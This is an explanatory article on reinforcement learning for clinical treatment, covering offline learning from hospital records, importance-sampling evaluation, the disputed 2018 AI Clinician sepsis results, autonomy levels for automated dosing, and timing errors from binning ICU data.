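# Reinforcement learning in clinical care: from decision support to automatic treatment

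## Learned treatment rules and the steps from advice to automatic treatment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning for finding the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over time. It became known when RL programs learned to play Atari games and beat a top human player at Go. Medical researchers took it up because much of treatment also consists of linked decisions. A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sets a dose of fluid, watches the blood pressure, and then sets the next dose for a patient whose condition the first dose has changed. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 and found the work concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health, with a sharp rise since 2020.

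Researchers have tested nearly all treatment rules learned through RL only on past records. The few that reach patients mostly advise a clinician, who decides. Some devices do treat patients automatically, but that doesn't require RL. How a rule was developed is separate from how much control it has over treatment. For example, an insulin pump can act all night on a control formula that engineers wrote by hand, while a dosing rule learned from thousands of patients may only display a number on a screen.

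### How treatment becomes a learning problem

To pose a treatment as an RL problem, researchers have to fix six things, and Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, set them out in the standard way. The *state* is the patient's condition at the moment of decision: glucose, blood pressure, kidney function and whatever else matters. The *action* is the treatment choice, such as an infusion rate. The *transition* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The *reward* is the number the learner maximises, for example a positive score for survival and a negative one for death. The *discount factor*, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts beside an immediate one. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives an action for each state.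 Learning is then a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots\,\big]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward after the first action, $r_2$ the reward after the second, and so on. Each reward depends on the current state, the action taken and the next state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen to the patient under the policy, since the same dose does not always have the same effect.

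In an invented example of the formula, an intensive care patient is on an insulin infusion that a nurse adjusts every hour. The latest glucose reading is 220 mg/dL, and the target range is 70 to 180. Each hourly reading scores +1 if it is in range, −1 if it is above the range, and −10 if it is below 70, which can be dangerous. The calculation uses γ = 0.9 and covers the next three hours.

A small increase in insulin leads to readings of 190, 160 and 140, for a total of −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71. A large increase leads to readings of 150, 110 and 90, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. In some patients, though, the large increase overshoots and the third reading is 60, for a total of 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2. Which action is better depends on how often this happens, which the transition probabilities specify. If one patient in ten overshoots, the large increase averages about 1.82, which is still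 better than the small increase. The small increase is better only if the chance of overshooting is above about 22%.

Many clinicians would refuse a one-in-ten chance of dangerously low glucose to reach the target an hour sooner, but the chosen reward values favour taking it. Raising the penalty tenfold, to −100, lowers the break-even chance to about 2.4%, and no finite penalty brings it to zero. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, concludes that large negative rewards should not be the only way to express a hard clinical exclusion, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards. The alternative is a safety constraint, which limits what a policy may recommend or do, whatever its expected reward.

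Real rewards are harder to specify than this one. Survival matters most, but it is known only at the end and gives little information about which of forty earlier doses helped. Length of stay is known sooner, but Zhao notes that a policy rewarded for short stays can score well by discharging people too early. Frommeyer and colleagues add tolerability, cost, quality of life and how easily a patient can keep to the treatment. They also point out that short-term reward can conflict with long-term reward, as when the drug that works fastest is not the best one to start a course of several. The discount factor partly settles this trade-off by setting how much later outcomes count. An outcome a day away counts for about 8% of the same outcome now if the factor is 0.9 per hour, and about 79% if it is 0.99.

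The state is also a problem, because a hospital record gives only a partial view of the patient. Even its account of what the staff did can be misleading, because it may show that a drug was ordered but not when or whether it was given.

### Learning from old records

In games and robotics, an RL program usually learns by trying actions and adjusting to the results. With sick patients, this would mean giving doses to find out whether they do harm, which Frost and colleagues call unjustifiable outside a formal trial. The objection is weaker where a mistake would do little harm. Zhao considers cautious learning from live users acceptable for something like a low-risk health message, and *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of an RL system that encourages physical activity. For drugs and devices, researchers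 mostly use offline RL, which learns a policy from past records alone. They can also use simulators where good ones exist, as they do for diabetes.

The records show what happened under the behaviour policy, meaning the way clinicians actually treated the patients. Suppose doctors give high doses of a drug mainly to patients who look grey and clammy. These patients die more often, so high doses are associated with death in the data. An algorithm that is given doses and deaths, but nothing about the patient's skin, will learn to avoid the high dose even if it saves lives. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when the reasons for a treatment also affect the outcome. If the records captured every reason, an analyst could compare similar patients who were treated differently, but they never capture them all. A larger database with the same gap produces the same error with less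 apparent uncertainty.

Confounding can also make a learned policy look better than it is. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) describes a case from an analysis of treatment against blood clots in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. In an ordinary regression, the link between severe illness and bad outcomes makes a treatment look harmful. In the offline RL analysis, the same link was part of the final reward and made the learned policy look favourable. A researcher expecting the familiar form of the bias would have looked for an error in the opposite direction.

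Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from old records how patients would have fared under a new policy, even though nobody treated them that way. One family of methods gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Over a long series of decisions, however, few records match. If the policy and the doctors agree on half of all decisions, fewer than one record in a thousand will match across ten decisions in a row. In the stroke registry, only 2.5% of prescriptions were for anticoagulants, and the usable information after reweighting fell to the equivalent of 0.21% of the sample. Another family builds a statistical model of how patients respond and uses it to predict outcomes under the new policy. These estimates vary less, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. Hybrid methods combine the two approaches.

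None of this removes confounding. Zhao advises reporting several estimators but treating their agreement only as a diagnostic, because they share assumptions about what the record contains. "Conservative" learning algorithms, which keep a policy close to what doctors did, reduce guesswork about rare actions but also cannot account for causes missing from the record.

### Four steps of autonomy

When the insulin rule described earlier is installed in a hospital in shadow mode, the software computes an insulin rate every hour from live patient data, but the treating staff never see it. Researchers can find out whether the glucose readings arrive in time, how often the software fails and where its rates differ from the nurses'. Because no patient receives the software's rates, researchers cannot tell whether those rates would have been better.

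In decision support, the recommended rate appears on a screen, and a clinician decides before anything reaches the patient. Clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore the recommendation, so a trial tests what Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy rather than the rule alone. Even a good rule has no effect if the nurses ignore it. If they catch the worst suggestions of a poor rule, it may do little harm, and the trial would not reveal how poor the rule was.

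In supervised automatic treatment, the system acts without a person first deciding on each action, but someone watches and can stop it. For example, a pump changes its own rate while a nurse is at the bedside. This is normally closed-loop control, in which the device measures the patient, computes a dose, delivers it and measures again. In unsupervised automatic treatment, the same loop runs within set limits but no person watches each action, for instance while the patient sleeps at home. Such a device needs a fallback mode, a simpler and safer behaviour it switches to when sensors, software or the patient's state leave the expected range.

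Published scales divide the steps from advice to automatic treatment differently, and their terms can be confusing. The American Medical Association (AMA) has a scale for billing, as part of CPT, the code set American insurers use to track and pay for medical services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, last revised in May 2026, sorts software into three classes. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data and leaves all interpretation to the physician. Augmentative software derives a measure, such as a risk score, that contributes to care. Autonomous software reaches its own clinical conclusions, and is divided into three levels. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the classes were meant to describe a machine's work in relation to the physician's.

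At Level I of the autonomous class, the software recommends a treatment and a physician must accept or reject it. This is decision support, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* calls a similar arrangement "advisory". Level II software gives a physician a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it takes effect. Level III software acts and continues unless a physician intervenes. Levels II and III are both automatic treatment, but the AMA's wording leaves unclear whether the treatment is supervised in the sense used here. The association asks for oversight at Level III, "typically over multiple interventions", which a doctor could provide by reviewing a week of pump data in one sitting. Shadow mode has no class because it provides no billable service.

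Medical billing codes already use these labels. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (2026) counts 43 codes that use the classification, up from one in 2021. Their subjects include insulin dosing.

### What a reviewing clinician contributes

The most important distinction is between decision support and the more automatic steps beyond it, because clinicians no longer review treatment before it is given in those later steps. That review serves several purposes.

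A clinician brings in facts missing from the record. For example, a nurse may know that somebody stopped the patient's feed ten minutes ago, although the entry will not reach the computer for another hour. An insulin rule working from the last reading would continue as before. Unrecorded facts like this also cause confounding when the algorithm is trained, and at the bedside they are often the best reason to overrule it. Removing the clinician exposes the patient to errors from missing facts in both training and treatment.

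Review also lets a clinician veto a suggestion. Safety constraints can block some suggestions automatically, such as doses above a ceiling, but only a clinician can object to a problem the designers didn't foresee. However, clinicians may not use their veto effectively. Zhao cites research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, and on alert fatigue, in which too many warnings dull people's responses. A clinician who approves every suggestion within two seconds has a veto only formally, so studies need to record how often staff override a system and how long they take to respond.

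The few minutes between a recommendation and a dose also give time for a new laboratory result to arrive or a colleague to ask a question. This delay keeps a software fault from reaching every patient on a ward at once, but a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may not have minutes to spare. The AMA's Level II keeps some of the delay by building a pause into the software.

Finally, the clinician carries responsibility. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that when AI assists a professional, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision, just as for a misread diagnostic test. Some commentators argue that a doctor who ignores an accurate and widely used tool may be negligent too. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue that a machine can never take over this responsibility,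 because moral agency requires both autonomy and sentience, and AI systems lack self-awareness. They conclude that responsibility must rest with the people who design, sell and use the systems, and they also oppose fully automated systems in medicine. One can accept their premise without opposing full automation, provided the law specifies in advance which of those people is responsible for a dose that no doctor approved.

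### The evidence ladder

Zhao sets out six levels of evidence for justifying a policy's move from one step of autonomy to the next. Each level depends on those below it but does not replace them.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem as posed match the clinical decision? | Review by those affected; reasons for the choice of states, actions and rewards |
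| Identification | Can the old records support the comparison? | Checks on confounding, missing data, timing, and how often each action occurs |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimators, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, altered assumptions, shifted conditions, worst cases |
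| Prospective study | Does the system help in real work? | Silent trials, randomised designs, controlled rollout |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Monitoring, response to drift, renewed audits |

For the insulin rule, formulation would mean asking intensive care staff whether −10 is a fair penalty for a low reading, and identification would mean checking whether nurses ever made large increases at 220 mg/dL. An estimated reward means little until both steps are done. Zhao insists on checking the data before any optimisation because a learned policy may recommend rare actions where the records offer the least support. Stress testing would change the penalty and see whether the recommended doses change with it. If a small adjustment yields a quite different policy, the researchers have found a fault in their specification and cannot claim to have found the best policy.

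The prospective stage has its own sequence of steps: replay and simulation, validation at other sites, shadow mode, limited decision support, and then controlled trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a September 2026 review of drug treatment for an irregular heartbeat, recommends nearly the same order and rejects autonomous prescribing by AI until evidence from such testing exists.

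A system can rank high on the ladder's rungs, which measure evidence, and low on the steps of autonomy, which measure authority, or the reverse. Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require, but sets no thresholds. The ladder is one author's proposal, based on a narrative review, and doesn't bind any regulator. It is mainly useful for identifying which kinds of evidence a study lacks.

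### How far the studies have climbed

In an early review of intensive care research, *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2024), Otten, Jagesar and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2022 and included 36 of 1,033 papers. Thirty described prototypes or modelling work, and six were validation studies. Every paper reported that its algorithm outperformed the clinicians, always on retrospective data. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in every paper, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated their policies, and found no study that showed better outcomes for patients. The uniformly favourable results are a reason to doubt these comparisons, since a test that every algorithm passes can't distinguish good algorithms from bad ones.

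Four more years of work changed the proportions only slightly. Before running a simulated trial of their own, Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 offline RL studies in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five used only retrospective evaluation, and two used a simulator, both for type 1 diabetes. Three reached a prospective trial in humans: one of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, one of insulin dosing in type 2 diabetes, and a pilot of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

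The 50 papers they list also draw on a narrow range of data. Thirty-six used some version of MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records from a single hospital in Massachusetts. Repeated success on MIMIC is weak evidence that a method would work at a hospital that treats patients and keeps records differently, and studies that share a data source cannot count as 36 independent confirmations. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned sepsis doses from hospital records, is among the 45 evaluated only retrospectively.

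## The AI Clinician: sepsis doses learned from hospital records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels relax, blood pressure falls, and too little oxygen reaches the tissues. Alongside antibiotics, doctors raise the pressure mainly with intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that constrict the vessels and act almost at once. The usual target is a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives the current international definition of septic shock, in which the patient still needs vasopressors to hold that pressure despite adequate fluid, and has a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen.

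Excess fluid collects in the tissues and strains the organs, and the wrong vasopressor dose can also injure the patient. Decades of research haven't settled how much fluid a given patient needs or when to start vasopressors, so doctors' practices vary widely. This variation is useful to RL researchers because a learner can only compare treatments that somebody has tried. Zhao calls sepsis the field's recurring benchmark, in part because the outcome is serious and large databases exist.

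### Building the system

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a version of the Massachusetts database. They learned candidate policies from 80% of the admissions (13,666) and used the other 3,417 to choose among them. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's data, from around the onset of sepsis, into 4-hour blocks, giving at most 18 decisions per patient.

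They defined the states with a clustering algorithm, which sorted the 4-hour blocks into 750 groups with similar values of 48 variables, such as age, heart rate, laboratory values and urine output. A patient might be in state 517 in the morning and state 212 by the afternoon. Each action combined two doses, the total fluid and the highest vasopressor rate in the block. Each dose had five levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors had given, so there were 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards, and the discount factor was 0.99 per block.

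The researchers then counted how often patients in each state who received each dose combination moved to each other state. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times. From these counts, the expected total reward of giving dose $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $T$ is the estimated probability of moving to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward on arrival and $V(s')$ is the expected reward from there on. The algorithm began with a random policy, computed these values, switched every state to its highest-valued dose, and repeated the two steps until nothing changed. The finished policy is a lookup table with one recommended dose combination for each of the 750 states.

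When doctors judge that a dying patient can't recover, they may stop vasopressors so that the patient can die in comfort. An algorithm built on the assumption that every decision aims at survival will learn the wrong lesson from such records. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, had come off them by the end of the data and died within the next 24 hours. That rule is a guess at the doctors' intentions, and it would miss a patient who moved to comfort care and died two days later. The guess matters because, according to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, the share of intensive care deaths that follow withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84% across studies, and the records carry no label for the goal of care.

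### The 2018 result

Clustering starts from random points, and different starts give different states. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used similar sepsis data to learn a policy from 100 clusters, then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random start. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their system and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

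They tested this version on the separate eICU Research Institute Database (eRI), which had records of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. The database lacked data on survival at 90 days, so they used death in hospital as the outcome. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the system's advice.

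Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system had analysed the records of 96,000 patients. That figure combines the admissions used for learning, selection and testing, and the system learned from about one in seven of them.

The gap between the doctors' 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5 is suspiciously large. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion from value to mortality, $V\approx\gamma^{T}(100-200m)$, where $m$ is the share of patients who die and $T$ is the average number of blocks. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 14 blocks, about the average in MIMIC-III, the doctors' value corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in the eRI hospitals. The AI Clinician's value corresponds to a mortality between 1% and 2%. This figure would be higher if short stays dominated the estimate, but even with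 no discounting it would be below 8%. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed. It's hard to believe that new doses of two familiar treatments would cut deaths by more than half, so the method behind the estimate needs a close look.

### How importance sampling works

The method is importance sampling, a form of the reweighting described earlier, and its weights come from a short derivation. Under any policy π, the probability of a patient's whole course is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the dose and the probability of the next state:

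$$p_\pi(\text{course})=p(s_1)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Now divide the probability of a course under the new policy, $\pi_1$, by its probability under the doctors' behaviour policy, $\pi_0$. The starting state and the transitions are the same in both, so they cancel, and only the doses remain:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If doctors gave a certain dose half the time in some state and the new policy always gives it, the ratio for that step is 2. Three such steps in a row give a weight of 8. If at any step the doctor chose a dose that the new policy never gives, the weight is zero. Multiplying each patient's total reward $G$ by that patient's weight and averaging over all patients gives an estimate of the new policy's value. The estimate is right with enough patients, and it doesn't require a model of how the disease develops.

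The states must include everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome, because confounding is a problem here too. The analyst must also accurately estimate, from the same records, how likely the doctors were to choose each dose. Small probabilities matter most because dividing by them produces the largest weights.

The simple average also swings wildly. When Gottesman and colleagues tried it on sepsis data, they got values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100. Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights:

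$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This keeps the answer within the range of rewards that patients actually received, at the price of some bias in small samples. It can't make up for a lack of relevant patients, though. To see how many patients an estimate really rests on, statisticians compute the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, the effective sample size is 100² / 8,290, or about 1.2, and the estimate is little more than that one patient's outcome.

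### When almost nobody matches

Suppose the new policy recommends a single dose combination in each state, and doctors choose it 40% of the time at each of 18 steps. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy at every step is 0.4¹⁸, or about 7 in 100 million. Among 17,083 patients, the expected number of full matches is about 0.001. Patients without a full match get a weight of zero, so there would almost certainly be no patients left to average.

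In real data, a few patients match the policy, mainly because their stays were short. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy with 750 states and found that, of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had nonzero weight. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, against 13 for the whole group. Only 167 patients matched even the most favourable policy the researchers could construct, which always takes the doctors' most common action in each state.

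*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the sample. Even a policy that imitates the doctors' most common choices reaches only 4.3%. That figure is an upper bound, because the effective sample size from the formula can never exceed the number of patients with non-zero weights.

Komorowski and colleagues knew about this problem and softened their policy for the evaluation. The softened policy gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. No ratio is then zero, so every patient keeps some weight, but the weights remain extremely unequal. If the doctors in the example spread their other 60% of choices evenly over the 24 remaining combinations, a match multiplies a patient's weight by about 2.5 and a mismatch divides it by 60. A patient with one more mismatch than another therefore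 has about 1/150 of the other's weight. In a cohort of 17,083, about three patients would match at 15 of the 18 steps, 18 patients at 14 steps and 76 at 13 steps. The top three would hold about 96% of the total weight, for an effective sample size of about 3. In roughly one such cohort in three, a patient would match at 16 or more steps and alone hold nearly all the weight.

Another drawback of softening is that it evaluates a different policy from the one a hospital would use. Over 18 steps of the softened policy, about one patient in six would receive at least one dose that the system advised against. More randomness would spread the weights more evenly, but the estimate would then describe a policy even further from the advice. Gottesman and colleagues suggest a more natural way to get the same benefit. If the software shows several reasonable options and lets the doctor choose, more of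 the old records are relevant to evaluating it, and the doctor's judgement stays part of the treatment.

### The dispute over the score

Komorowski and colleagues had also scored a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressors to anyone. It scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, wrote that this result "does not pass the smell test" and argued that the same fault had inflated both this policy's score and the AI Clinician's.

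The explanation for the no-treatment result is uncontroversial. The only patients whose care matches a policy of no treatment are those who received none, and they were the least ill. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect in their own data. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) also accepted this explanation but denied that it applied to their system. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, they wrote, so its high score can't come from leaving healthy patients untreated. They added that the doctors' own policy is closer to no treatment than the AI Clinician's is, yet scored lowest of the three.

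The second argument fails because when analysts score the doctors' policy on their own records, every ratio is 1 and every patient counts equally, so there is no selection, however often the doctors withheld drugs. The first argument shows that the AI Clinician differs from a policy of no treatment, but not that the patients who dominate its score were typical. A breakdown of the weights by severity of illness would have answered that question, but the reply doesn't include one.

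Jeter and colleagues raised a related point about the hardest cases, patients who die despite good care. Their deaths count against the doctors, but if the AI Clinician would have treated them differently, their weights are close to zero and the deaths barely affect its score. Komorowski and colleagues answered that a disagreement removes a record from the comparison regardless of who was right. That is true, and it would do no harm in a very large sample, because the few very sick patients whose treatment did match would carry extra weight and represent the others. But when the effective sample size is only a handful of patients, there may be no very sick patients whose treatment matched.

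Jeter and colleagues also claimed that importance sampling had led the system to learn to avoid difficult patients. This seems to be a mistake, since the learning stage used the transition counts and not the importance weights. But the weights helped decide which of the 500 versions was chosen, and choosing the highest scorer out of 500 favours versions whose scores were too high by luck. Komorowski and colleagues also kept one AI policy fixed and varied their estimate of the doctors' behaviour 500 times. The AI policy's lower bound stayed above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these runs, so about a third showed no clear advantage.

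Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system and published the advice it gave for one patient. The patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch, and the rebuilt system recommended no treatment. The reply is convincing on this point. The rebuild was a different model, because it used one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The example was also one unusual case, in which the real doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours. But the worry doesn't depend on that example, because Gottesman and colleagues independently saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm chose an approach that doctors had hardly ever tried.

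Komorowski and colleagues regarded their limit on rare actions as protection against this. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% had received it.

The two groups also disagreed about the use of 4-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a nurse can start a vasopressor and the pressure can recover. The record may then show a vasopressor alongside normal pressure, and Jeter and colleagues feared that the system would learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. They had already listed another timing problem in 2018: the system received some laboratory results before the doctors could have seen them.

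Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include credit for keeping blood pressure up, because a learner rewarded only for survival may never discover what vasopressors are for. The reply rejected this change, citing trials in which treatments that improved short-term measurements led to worse survival. Both objections are sound, and the hospital records aren't enough to decide between them.

Critics also objected to the external test because the researchers had excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units in eRI for incomplete data. The researchers replied that they had set this rule in advance, which is a reasonable defence, but the test still covered only units with good records. Neither side thought the system was fit for patients. Komorowski and colleagues said it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and had called for prospective trials from the start.

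### Lower mortality where doses matched

The 2018 paper had a second piece of evidence that looks independent of importance sampling and is easier to grasp. In the eRI data, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI Clinician's advice, and it rose as doses moved further from the advice in either direction. A graph of mortality against this difference is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. The pattern suggests that following the advice saves lives but does not prove it.

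Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for three policies: one they had learned from MIMIC-III, one that picks doses at random, and one that never treats anybody. All three curves were again U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

The graph shows that sicker patients get more drugs, as the no-treatment policy makes clear. That policy always advises a dose of zero, so the difference between its advice and the actual dose is the actual dose. Patients who received nothing match the advice perfectly, and few of them died, since they weren't very ill. Many of the patients on large doses, which are far from the advice, died because they were in shock.

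A random policy produces the same pattern because of the way researchers group the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical doses in all but the top group are close to zero on the graph's scale. Unless a policy recommends the top group, the difference between the dose it recommends and the actual dose is again roughly equal to the actual dose.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out a further weakness in the AI Clinician's graph. They had averaged the differences between recommended and actual doses over each patient's stay. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less therefore counted as having received exactly the recommended dose.

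A good policy would also produce the U, so the graph doesn't show whether the advice is good or bad. To find out, researchers would have to compare equally ill patients who differed only in whether their doctors' choices matched the advice, and a randomised trial is the reliable way to get such patients.

### Later checks on the same data

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both the AI Clinician paper and, with Gottesman, the 2018 evaluation guide. Members of the guide's group published shorter guidelines in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019. The 2018 guide recommends that researchers inspect the distribution of weights, stay close to what doctors already do and have clinicians examine the states, the reward and the final policy. It also advises more modest goals, such as small changes to existing practice. Researchers can use the records to learn which of the doctors' choices worked best,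 but not to discover an excellent treatment that nobody tried.

Five years later Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how much the choice of method affects which policy ranks best. They fixed some problems in the data for the AI Clinician's sepsis task, then compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients and with three rewards. With repeated runs, this came to 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from RL algorithms, one was a network trained only to imitate doctors, and five were naive rules such as random doses, maximum doses or no drugs.

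With a reward based on an early-warning score for deterioration, weighted importance sampling gave the doctors −4.39, random dosing −3.84 and the best RL algorithm −3.79, where a number closer to zero is better. The RL algorithm's agreement with the doctors' doses was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitating network. Nobody believes that random doses are better for sepsis than a doctor's, so the estimator must be at fault, and its nearly identical score for the RL algorithm is no more reliable.

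The ranking also changed with the reward. When only survival counted, RL generally beat the naive rules. When the reward followed a score of organ failure, each RL algorithm won fewer comparisons than the network that copied doctors. Hybrid estimators, which should be accurate if either the weights or the patient model is right, did not help, apparently because both were wrong. Luo and colleagues found groups in which RL looked better than both imitation and the doctors, including patients whose risk fell quickly but fluctuated a lot. Because those results rest on the same estimators, they at most suggest which patients to study further.

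Some recent work reports such weaknesses. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) gives the effective sample size and the largest weight alongside its value estimates. For a random policy on 500 held-out patients, the effective sample size was 1.0, and one patient accounted for almost 99% of the total weight. The study also cites earlier sepsis research with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, similar to the invented example above. It presents its own values as estimates of reward under a stated procedure and makes no claim about mortality.

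Effective sample size measures how much information is left, but not whether the weights have made the comparison fair. If they have, the reweighted patients should resemble the full group in age, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics, a property called covariate balance. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) checked this for the sepsis problem and found that balance was achievable for about the first two time steps. The usual techniques for limiting large weights, such as capping them or dividing by their sum, made the check useless because it increasingly indicated balance, whether or not it existed, as the underlying estimate became more uncertain. Balance improved when there were fewer possible actions, and shorter records might help too. Old records are therefore better suited to a narrow question, such as when to start a particular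 drug, than to 18 consecutive choices among 25 doses.

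## Two studies of timing errors in the training data

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times. A nurse may check blood pressure every few minutes during a collapse and once an hour on a quiet night. Most RL algorithms expect decisions at regular steps, so researchers divide each record into equal time windows, a process called binning. They usually average the measurements within each window and combine the treatments into a single action. The AI Clinician, for example, used four-hour windows. Of the 50 offline RL studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data to a regular schedule, and 16 used four-hour windows.

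Two studies published in 2026 found that timing errors can reverse cause and effect in the training data, and they describe different ways this happens.

### One patient in a four-hour window

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is steady until 9:00, when it falls to 52 mmHg. A nurse starts a vasopressor at 9:15, and the pressure recovers. The half-hourly readings from 8:00 are 75, 74, 52, 66, 72, 75, 76 and 76. Their average is 71, above the usual target of 65, and five of the eight readings were taken after the drug started. The summary for 8:00 to 12:00 therefore shows a normal pressure and a vasopressor. If an algorithm treats the summary as the state and the drug as the response to it, the recovery looks like the reason for the drug. Jeter and colleagues feared that the AI Clinician made this error.

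The resulting policy also can't work at the bedside as it did in training. It learned to choose each dose from summaries that included that dose's effects, but software choosing a dose at noon has only the readings taken by then.

*Off by a Beat* (Tang et al., 2026) studied this misalignment, which is a form of look-ahead bias. It corrects the problem by shifting the data one step, so that each window's summary is paired with the next window's treatment. No state then contains readings from after the dose.

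The shift fixes that problem but can create another. Suppose the patient's average pressure was 76 from 4:00 to 8:00 and 74 from 12:00 to 16:00. The algorithm would then learn from these numbers:

| Version of events | Pressure before the drug | Pressure after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 52 at 9:00 | 66 at 9:30, 72 at 10:00 |
| Summary and drug from the same window | 71 (8:00–12:00) | 74 (12:00–16:00) |
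| One-step shift | 76 (4:00–8:00) | 71 (8:00–12:00) |

In the shifted data, a doctor appears to have given a vasopressor to a patient with a pressure of 76, after which the pressure fell. This makes the fall that prompted the drug look like part of its effect. Neither version contains the reading of 52, and no alignment can represent a decision made at 9:15 because the data change only at 8:00 and 12:00.

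### Reversed order in real insulin records

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Massachusetts database, and looked for glucose readings that staff had acted on. They found 39,342 cases in which a reading above 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL) came a median of 14 minutes before staff increased the insulin. In another 2,049 cases, a reading below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) came a median of 8 minutes before staff reduced or stopped the insulin.

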